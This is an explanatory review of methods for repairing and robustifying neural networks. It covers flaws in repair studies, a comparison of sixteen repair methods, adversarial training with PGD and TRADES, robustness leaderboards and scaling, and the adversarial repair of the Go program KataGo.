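A repair can look more effective than it is if researchers compare it only with weak baselines. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software-engineering venues that propose ways of testing neural networks. Only nine of them used the tests to improve a network, and seven of those never checked whether the improvement came simply from the extra training. Six of the nine used no data augmentation while retraining, three used basic kinds such as image transformations, and none used a strong method.

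Ghamizi and colleagues took a WideResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 40 more epochs on the same data, using a well-chosen learning-rate schedule. They added no failures or corrupted images. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.5% to 70.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed (94.8% before, 94.6% after).

This result can be compared with those of *DeepRepair* by converting the accuracy gain into a repair rate. The network had been wrong on 42.5% of the corrupted images and gained 12.9 points, so the extra training must have corrected at least 30% of its errors, and more if it also caused new ones. FSGMix and SENSEI corrected 12% and 11% of errors on the WideResNet of Yu and colleagues, with 1,000 failures to learn from. The comparison is rough because the networks, corrupted images and training schedules differed. Still, it strengthens the suspicion that some of the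 methods compared with DeepRepair could have performed better, and it suggests that every repair study should include plain further training as a baseline.

Ghamizi and colleagues then selected part of the training data using scores that software engineers had proposed for finding useful test images. None of the scores did as well as the plain extra training. Selecting by neuron coverage, which counts how many units a set of images activates, gave 62.9% accuracy on corrupted images. With another score, the network's accuracy fell to about 10%. Replacing half of the training images with augmented ones gave 67.2%, and replacing half with adversarial examples gave 73.9%.

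They repeated the experiment on five networks that had already gone through adversarial training. Plain extra training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2 to 7 points, but four of the five networks became easier to attack. Each accuracy figure for corrupted images comes from 1,000 images, so gaps of two or three points between methods may be due to chance, though the 12.9-point gain is well above that.

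Another fault is data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the repair. Test generators usually alter existing images. If researchers train a network on altered versions of certain photographs and then test it on the same photographs, it can do well by remembering them. Seven of the nine papers did this. The other two kept some test images out of the repair data, which is better, but it is safest to make all repair data from training images.

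Ghamizi and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by running the same repair with and without it. For one network, repaired with neuron coverage and adversarial examples, leakage raised clean accuracy from 88.0% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 50.4% to 62.7%. These differences are larger than many of the improvements that repair papers report.

The overlap between repair and test photographs in the *DeepRepair* experiments probably does not explain DeepRepair's lead, since the competing methods could benefit more from it. Yu and colleagues also chose the version of each original network that scored best on the test photographs, when they should have used validation data. If anything, this slightly inflates the original networks' accuracy on clean images, so it can't explain the good clean accuracy after repair.

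### Sixteen methods on ordinary errors

You and colleagues tried to remove these faults by running 16 published methods under the same conditions. Six of the methods change the whole network, two change particular layers, and eight change selected units or weights. The experiment covered five image datasets, each with a different network:

| Dataset | Content | Network and layers | Accuracy before repair | Repair images |
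|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | LeNet5, 8 | 97.9% | 5,000 |
| UTKFace | faces, two classes | FaceNet, 11 | 90.3% | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | objects, ten classes | VGG16, 42 | 86.2% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10S | the same, partly without colour | ResNet18, 69 | 65.5% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | objects, 1,000 classes | DenseNet121, 249 | 71.7% | 25,000 |

They used half of the usual test images for repair and the other half for the final test. They chose which version of a repaired network to keep using separate validation images. They ran every method three times on each dataset and averaged the results. One small flaw is that the ImageNet validation images came from the training set, so the ready-made DenseNet121 had presumably been trained on them already.

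Four of the six whole-network methods are familiar: DeepRepair, FSGMix, HUDD and HybridRepair. The fifth, Apricot, trains extra networks on different parts of the training data. For each failing input, it then moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the extra networks that answer correctly and away from those that don't. The sixth, Editable Training, retrains the network with a changed objective so that engineers can later correct single errors with less effect on other answers.

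On average, these six methods corrected 14.82% of the errors. This takes the repair rate as a share of earlier errors, the reading needed to make sense of the published figures. The other two groups corrected at most about half as many. Yet accuracy rose by an average of only 0.17% in relative terms, which on the CIFAR-10 network would mean going from 86.2% to about 86.4%.

The CIFAR-10 network is wrong on 13.8% of its inputs, so correcting 14.82% of those errors would add about 2 points to its accuracy. If accuracy rises by only 0.15 points, new errors must have cancelled nearly all of that gain. The two figures are averages over several datasets, so this calculation illustrates how both can be true but is not a result for that network.

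You and colleagues also counted how often a repair met the modest standard of correcting more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset met it, and 10 of those 11 used whole-network methods. The 63 exclude another 17 combinations in which the method could not run, did not fit the network or lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Across all 80 combinations (16 methods on five datasets), 30 used whole-network methods. Ten of those 30 met the standard, and five lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

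Results varied widely between methods, which the averages don't show. Apricot, Editable Training and HUDD, which change the network or its training data more drastically, corrected more errors than the gentler fine-tuning of DeepRepair, FSGMix and HybridRepair. But FSGMix was the only whole-network method that didn't lower accuracy on any dataset. HUDD achieved a relative gain of about 5% on CIFAR-10S, where the network started with the most errors. It also had the advantage of training on new labelled photographs, whereas DeepRepair can only restyle old ones. HybridRepair and Apricot corrected largely different errors, so combining methods may help.

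In tests by You and colleagues, DeepRepair corrected about 23% of the errors on handwritten digits and 7% of those on faces, far below the 55 to 70% that Yu and colleagues reported for corrupted photographs. The results don't contradict each other, because You and colleagues used ordinary misclassifications, with no fog or noise added, so DeepRepair often had no common style to copy. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about how well augmentation repairs damage with a recognisable look, and none about adversarial training, which was not among the 16 methods.

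Repairs generally worked less well on the larger networks. Apricot corrected over 70% of LeNet5's errors on digits but only 2.62% of ResNet18's on CIFAR-10S, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The 70% represents few corrections, since LeNet5 had only about 105 errors among its 5,000 test digits. You and colleagues attribute the decline to the complexity of the network, but the larger networks were also tested on harder datasets, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Running the same methods on a small and a large network trained on the same images would have been more informative. You and colleagues recommend fine-tuning methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair for large networks, because these still corrected some errors on ImageNet without losing accuracy.

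None of this evidence covers language models or today's largest vision models. The study by You et al. used only image classifiers because all 16 methods were designed or implemented for them.

### Why engineers seldom use these methods

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025), by You, Wang and colleagues, reports interviews with 22 developers from various industries about testing networks that keep changing. In the comparison of repair methods, You and colleagues use these interviews to give two reasons why companies do not adopt such methods. Developers lack confidence in the published results because each method comes with its own datasets and experimental setup, some of which are faulty. They also fear that using a method designed to make answers correct will damage other properties they need, such as fairness or consistency with the previous version.

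Hanmo You led both studies, and the comparison was designed to answer those two concerns, so independent support is useful. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn and Yang gave 18 computer-vision practitioners a scenario with a failing model and asked how they would deal with it. The practitioners' approaches varied widely, and they generally did not use methods from research that might have helped.

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) describes in more detail what people do instead, though it draws on only four interviews, all with academic researchers. One researcher's model was especially inaccurate on names associated with a certain ethnicity, so the researcher looked for other datasets with many such names and retrained the model on them. HUDD also finds more data like the failures, but it uses a clustering algorithm where this approach relies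 on a person.

The same researcher distrusted tools meant to do everything, because each extra function adds an assumption that may later prove false. Another thought a tool could check simple things such as the dimensions of the data, but a combined program for testing, debugging and repair would be hard to maintain as datasets change. DeepRepair, for instance, assumes that failures share a look that style transfer can copy, and it is of little use once new failures do not.

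## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it give?

Adversarial training generates new failures against the current network at each training step, so it does not need failures that look alike. Under a standard attack, the best classifiers trained this way get about 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs right, and about 62% of the larger and more varied photographs in ImageNet. Ordinary classifiers get almost none right under attack. Engineers can also apply adversarial training briefly to a network already in use, which is much faster than long adversarial training but usually gives less robustness.

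### The worst change within a budget

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its standard form. As in SENSEI, the goal is to find the weights with the lowest average loss when each input undergoes the worst change $\delta$ in a set $S$. SENSEI's set contains rotations, shifts and similar operations, while $S$ here contains every change up to a fixed size. Size is most often measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps up or down, written $\epsilon = 8/255$, and for ImageNet it is 4/255. Another common measure is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

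If training made the loss small for every change in $S$, no attack within the budget could succeed. But nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Add a small random change to the image, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss.
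3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Move any value that has gone beyond the budget back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, for example, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks for CIFAR-10 using ten attack steps of 2/255 each.

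Suppose an image has only three pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier computes the score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$. It answers "cat", the correct answer, if the score is positive. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The attack has a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.06, and for simplicity it starts from the unaltered image.

| Stage | Pixel values | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
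| Start | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| After the first step | 0.44, 0.46, 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Second step, before projection | 0.38, 0.52, 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.81 |
| Second step, after projection | 0.40, 0.50, 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.74 |

The classifier now gives the wrong answer, and further steps would change nothing. The attack lowered the score by 0.6, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, $0.1 \times (3+2+1)$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so very small changes can add up in the same way. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 8/255 could move the score by almost 1.

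The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image, with the label "cat". With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 3.21, −1.74 and 1.10, and the constant rises from −0.5 to 0.02. The score for the original image is now 1.27, and the worst allowed change lowers it only to 0.66.

In a linear classifier, the harmful direction is the same everywhere, so a single step as large as the perturbation budget finds the same attack as several small steps. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image is altered, so several small steps usually find a more damaging change than one large step.

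PGD could still miss the worst change. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) describes the result as certified robustness, but it is experimental evidence, not a proof. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that networks needed far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

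### Separating mistakes from sensitivity

Some errors under attack would have happened without the attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) divides robust error, the share of inputs that the network gets wrong under attack, into natural error, the share it gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, the share it gets right until an allowed change makes it wrong. In the earlier example with ten images, the repaired network got two wrong without an attack and three more under attack, so its robust error was 20% + 30% = 50%.

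Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second is large if some allowed change to the image greatly alters the network's probabilities, whatever the correct label is. Suppose a network that chooses between dog and cat gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a dog and 0.6 on the attacked version. The first term is then 0.11, and the divergence in the second term is 0.23. With $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second term is 1.13, about ten times the first.

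This loss closely resembles AugMix's but uses one attacked image instead of two randomly altered ones. Here too, the second term rewards consistent answers whether or not they are right, so a high $\beta$ can lower clean accuracy.

### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. Their proof uses a simple setting in which the points in each class are scattered around a centre in $d$ dimensions. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), ordinary learning in this setting needs a constant number of examples however large $d$ is, while robust learning needs a number that grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

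A linear classifier shows why robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy does. With few examples, the classifier gets every weight slightly wrong. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel, because some push the score up and others push it down. An attacker can shift each input value in the direction that makes its weight's error count against the correct answer, so the errors add up. More examples make each error smaller.

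A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. This figure doesn't predict how many more photographs a network needs, because real photographs don't form such neat clouds. But Schmidt and colleagues also found a gap between ordinary and robust learning on common image datasets.

### Robust overfitting, and where augmentation comes in

A network trained in the ordinary way can often fit its training data completely and still do well on new images. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises, an effect called robust overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255, using an earlier version of the network reduced robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

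With early stopping alone, the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from comparing new methods with a version of PGD trained for too long.

If a shortage of data causes the overfitting, data augmentation should help, but in earlier experiments Cutout and MixUp only slowed the decline in robust accuracy and did no better than stopping training early. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a benefit by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training. Averaging works better if the network performs well throughout the period being averaged, and augmentation keeps it performing well for longer. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised robust accuracy from 57.20% to about 60.1% without outside data.

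CutMix worked best. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the same research, Rebuffi and colleagues report that with CutMix, the averaged network's robust accuracy kept rising throughout training, but Cutout still led to overfitting.

Adding generated images to the training data helps more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images from diffusion models and compared versions of the generator. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Reducing the FID from 4.03 to 2.98 raised clean accuracy from 87.8% to 88.1% and robust accuracy by about 0.2 points. That gain is small, but a good generator can also supply almost any number of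 images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the best robust accuracy Wang and colleagues achieved was 70.69%.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated pictures and got 71.7%, whereas Adamkiewicz and colleagues had poor results with text-to-image models. A likely explanation is that the CIFAR-10 generators had learned from CIFAR-10 itself, so their pictures covered much the same range as the test photographs. With hundreds of millions of pictures, the network also rarely trains on the same one twice and has little chance to memorise it.

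### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two forms of PGD that set their own step sizes, a search for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer, and a search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The table gives the leading results that *VanillaBench* took from the leaderboard in July 2026.

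| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On ImageNet, an attacker who may change each pixel value by at most 4 steps can make the model get about 17 of every 79 correct answers wrong. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 29 percentage points since 2017. The real improvement is probably larger, because newer models are tested with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks used then. CIFAR-100, which has similarly small pictures but ten times as many classes, is still much harder.

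Progress on the leaderboard has slowed, and its newest network dates from 2024. All four leading entries use *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added to networks after adversarial training. In each channel of signals inside the network, it replaces values close to the channel's average with that average, so small disturbances no longer pass through. The leading CIFAR-10 entry has the same architecture as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 73.71%, so MeanSparse may account for a gain of about 1.6 points. Blocking small signals can also hide useful gradients from an attacker, which would make a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack's gradient-free search offers some protection against this mistake.

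In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers to test whether such networks categorize pictures as people do. The best of the four scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. The researchers generated 1,008 pictures that one classifier confidently put in one category and another in a different one. Sixty people then chose between the two categories.

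Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made with it. The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers used to make each picture always gave opposite answers, so the result shows only that none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network can therefore resist small changes to ordinary photographs and still classify unusual pictures differently from people.

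### Would more data and larger networks be enough?

To find out how far scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fitted formulas to the losses. At their simplest, these have the form

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. (The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to PGD's step and TRADES's constant.) The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ stays. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. Even with perfect pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%.

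The formula has proved useful at ordinary scales. According to the formula, the previous best network was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 79 million weights, instead of 267 million, on more pictures with the same computing budget. The smaller network did about one point better.

The forecast for very large scales is much less certain. Reaching human accuracy would take an estimated $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the study's best network needed. This estimate extrapolates a curve far beyond the data and assumes one training method, one family of networks and one dataset, and a better method could change the curve.

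An experiment with people by Bartoldson and colleagues gives another reason to expect a limit on robustness. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify these attacked images. In 727 cases, fewer than two of the four gave the original label and no person gave it with high confidence. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images invalid. An attacked photograph of a horse, for instance, may no longer look like a horse. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

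If people classified all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This gives the prediction some support, but three colleagues are a small sample, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these difficult images. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the network still misclassifies many images that people would classify correctly.

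Adversarial training limits the size of perturbations so that images still match their labels. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that training attacks, like test attacks, sometimes produce images that no longer match, so invalid images may matter for training as well as testing.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. That figure is an average over random changes, masks and other distortions, none of which uses the network's gradients to search for the worst change. It therefore provides little evidence about the maximum robustness a network can reach against PGD or AutoAttack.

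### Fine-tuning a network that is already in use

A company with a failing classifier would rather not retrain it from scratch. Jeddi and colleagues therefore took ordinary trained networks and gave them only ten epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training. The learning rate starts low to preserve what the network has already learned, then rises, and soon falls again to prevent overfitting.

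On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took 486 minutes, compared with 5,418 for full adversarial training. The fine-tuned network reached 51.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the fully trained one. On ImageNet, at 2/255, fine-tuning gave 43.0% robust accuracy in 32 hours, and full training gave 45.0% in about 280 hours.

The CIFAR-10 comparison used a weak baseline, so these results don't establish that fine-tuning is as good as full adversarial training. The fully trained network was an early one, and early stopping would probably have improved it. With 500,000 extra images in its ordinary training, the fine-tuned network reached 52.8%. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, list a fully adversarially trained network with the same architecture and extra training data that scored 59.1% at the same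 budget under stronger attacks.

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned ordinary networks, but for robustness to three kinds of budget at once, which is harder. Neither robustness nor clean accuracy was competitive. Networks that were already robust to one kind of budget adapted much faster. Three epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised one such network's accuracy under an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, from 8.1% to 58.3%, but lowered its accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack by 11.3 points.

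A deployed network's existing weights are still a good starting point if the adversarial training that follows is long enough. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a ConvNeXt-T network adversarially for 50 epochs. It reached 37.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 when it started from random weights, and 41.6% when it started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. Adding strong augmentation, including CutMix and MixUp, raised the second figure to 46.5%, and extending training to 300 epochs raised it to 48.6%. Strong augmentation had failed when they started from random weights. An existing network can therefore give engineers a better starting point, but they still have to do most of the adversarial training.

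Fine-tuning is riskier when the network must also learn a new task, as often happens when a company adapts a public model. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using six pretrained networks and five datasets. With a fixed attack budget of 4/255, a Swin network reached only 7.7% clean accuracy at classifying types of aircraft, because the attacks distorted the features it needed before it had learned to use them.

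Their remedy is to start with unaltered images and gradually raise the budget to its full size. The same network then reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy. The gradual increase improved clean accuracy in every case they report at 4/255, but robust accuracy at the full budget sometimes fell slightly. A repair that keeps the original task should be less affected by this problem, because the network has already been trained to recognize the classes.

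Brief adversarial fine-tuning has so far given the vision model CLIP modest protection. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes a method that uses attacked web images with their captions, the kind of data CLIP originally learned from, and works better than earlier methods that relied on labels. With additional loss terms that constrain the network's responses to attacked images, robust accuracy averaged 38.39% over several datasets and attacks. The attack budget was only 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet.

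## Do adversarially trained networks withstand attacks they were not trained on?

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. Adversarially trained image classifiers remain partly robust to some other kinds but lose nearly all their robustness against the rest. The Go program KataGo is an unusually well-studied example of adversarial training in a released system. Its developers trained it to handle a known losing pattern, and the attacking program that had found the pattern stopped winning. Researchers then trained new attackers, which often beat the retrained KataGo.

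### Why protection against one attack may not cover another

An $\ell_\infty$ budget allows small changes to every pixel value, while an $\ell_2$ budget also allows large changes to a few values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Each budget therefore allows changes that were not in the training of a network trained on the other.

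The two kinds of protection can also conflict. Suppose a picture has 101 values. In a picture of a cat, the first value is 1 and the other hundred are 0.1, and a picture of a dog has the same values with minus signs. A spread-out attack may change every value by up to 0.2, and a concentrated attack may change the values by a total of 2. The table shows what each attack can do to a picture of a cat.

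| What the classifier uses | Spread-out attack | Concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|
| The first value | 1 falls to 0.8: still "cat" | 1 falls to −1: "dog" |
| The sum of the other hundred | 10 falls to −10: "dog" | 10 falls to 8: still "cat" |

A classifier can resist either attack alone perfectly, but no classifier can resist both. The spread-out attack can turn the cat into a picture whose first value is 1 and whose other values are −0.1, and the concentrated attack can turn the dog into the same picture. Any label the classifier gives that picture will be wrong for one of the animals, so with equal numbers of cats and dogs it gets at most half right.

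Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, robustness to one type of attack must trade off against robustness to another. The trade-off need not be as severe for real photographs, which contain much more evidence, but Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on several attacks were less robust to each than networks trained on that attack alone. On the digits, training on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together gave a robust accuracy of only 50%.

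Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of that low figure to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points to the most harmful changes. The attacks used in training then become too weak to make the network much more robust. They also designed attacks that combine two kinds of change, which lowered accuracy further.

Engineers can train a network against several attacks by using, for each image, either the attack that gives the highest loss or all of the attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that neither method reliably gives the best worst-case result, and that their success varies between datasets. It proposes a single PGD attack that takes all the allowed kinds of change into account as it searches.

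All these methods require engineers to know the attacks in advance. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test from attacks not used in training, including four new ones, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection.

More recent measurements show that the protection is uneven. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested it on twelve kinds of attack. It classified 51% of the images correctly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, 54% under one based on JPEG compression, and 6% under StAdv, which warps the image slightly. It classified only 1.3% of the images correctly under all twelve. The higher scores may partly reflect weak attacks, and testing a network without adversarial training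 on the same attacks would help to show how much protection had carried over.

### Adding defences after release

Dai and colleagues designed continual robust training to let engineers add defences against new attacks without retraining from scratch or losing the old defences. They adversarially train the network for 100 epochs on the attacks known before release, then fine-tune it for ten epochs each time a new attack appears.

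Fine-tuning on the new attack alone can undo earlier protection. To reduce this forgetting, Dai and colleagues limit how far an attack can move the network's scores for the classes. Let $\Delta_1(x)$ and $\Delta_2(x)$ be the largest distances that two attacks can move the scores for image $x$. They prove that, with high probability, the losses under the two attacks satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_1(x_i)+\Delta_2(x_i)\big) + D$$

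where $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows. The idea is that if neither attack can move the scores far, both losses stay close to the loss on unaltered images, and so to each other.

Their training therefore adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the average distance that the current attack can move the scores. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but uses ordinary distance instead of KL divergence. It can directly reduce this distance only for attacks that engineers already have. The bound also depends on the distance for a future attack, so the theorem gives a reason to expect some protection but does not guarantee it.

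In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network was first trained on $\ell_2$ attacks and then exposed to warping (StAdv), $\ell_\infty$ attacks and recolouring, in that order. The table shows accuracy before and after the first update, which trained the network only on warping. The last column counts images that the network classified correctly under all four attacks, including the two it had not yet trained on.

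| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_2$ | Warping | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty, before update | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Without penalty, after update | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| With penalty, before update | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| With penalty, after update | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |

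The penalty cut the loss of $\ell_2$ robustness from about 24 points to about 8. Its effect was even larger before the update, when it raised accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 48.2%, although the network had never trained on warped images. That gain came from the initial training, which took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7, so a company would have had to spend the extra time before release.

The update also made both networks much weaker against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With the penalty, the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks fell from 31.3% to 21.1%. A test limited to the two known attacks would not have shown this drop, because accuracy under the worse of those two went up.

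Replaying old attacks during each update also helps. Dai and colleagues adapted a method of Croce and Hein that picks one known attack for each batch of images, favouring those that currently give the network a high loss. After all three updates, the network trained with replay and the penalty got 34.9% of images right under the worst of the four attacks, compared with 2.5% for a network trained only on the newest attack each time, without the penalty.

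Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image did slightly better, at 37.4%, but took 61 hours, compared with less than three and a half hours for the last update with replay and the penalty. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than the updates. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best.

Many deployed networks will not have had the penalty in their initial training, so Dai and colleagues also tried adding it only during fine-tuning, on 144 pairs of an old and a new attack on ImageNette. It usually helped, raising accuracy under the worse of the two attacks by up to 8.7 points. A version that needs less computation, because it uses random noise instead of searching for an attack, helped in initial training but often did harm in fine-tuning.

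These attacks search for new changes to each image, but the researchers chose the kinds of change in advance. A real attacker can instead develop an attack against the repaired network, called an adaptive attack. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a small example with a network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. After ten epochs of adversarial training, the original attacking program's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak spot, which accounted for most of its successes, while successful attacks on the old spot fell from 36,610 to 1,339.

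### The repair of KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo is an open-source program that normally plays far better than people. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores what follows from those moves. Search is measured in visits, and more visits make the program stronger. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

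An earlier research team trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% at ten million visits. It is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs.

The attacker won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo misjudged the danger to this group, and the attacker captured it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains that rules of thumb for ordinary groups fail when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are very rare in the games KataGo learns from, which it plays against itself. Wu adds that people can misjudge them too, but usually grasp the idea soon after someone explains it.

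KataGo's developers began the repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attacker's strategy. Go players then found more positions of this kind, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Because KataGo played on from each position, a single example could produce many different training games.

The repair worked against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the version released in May 2023, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that attacker. Tseng and colleagues report that the repaired program never lost to it.

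New attackers did much better. The table gives their results. Every attacker used 600 visits per move. The last column compares the computing power used to train each attacker with that used to train KataGo.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Training compute relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
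| December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
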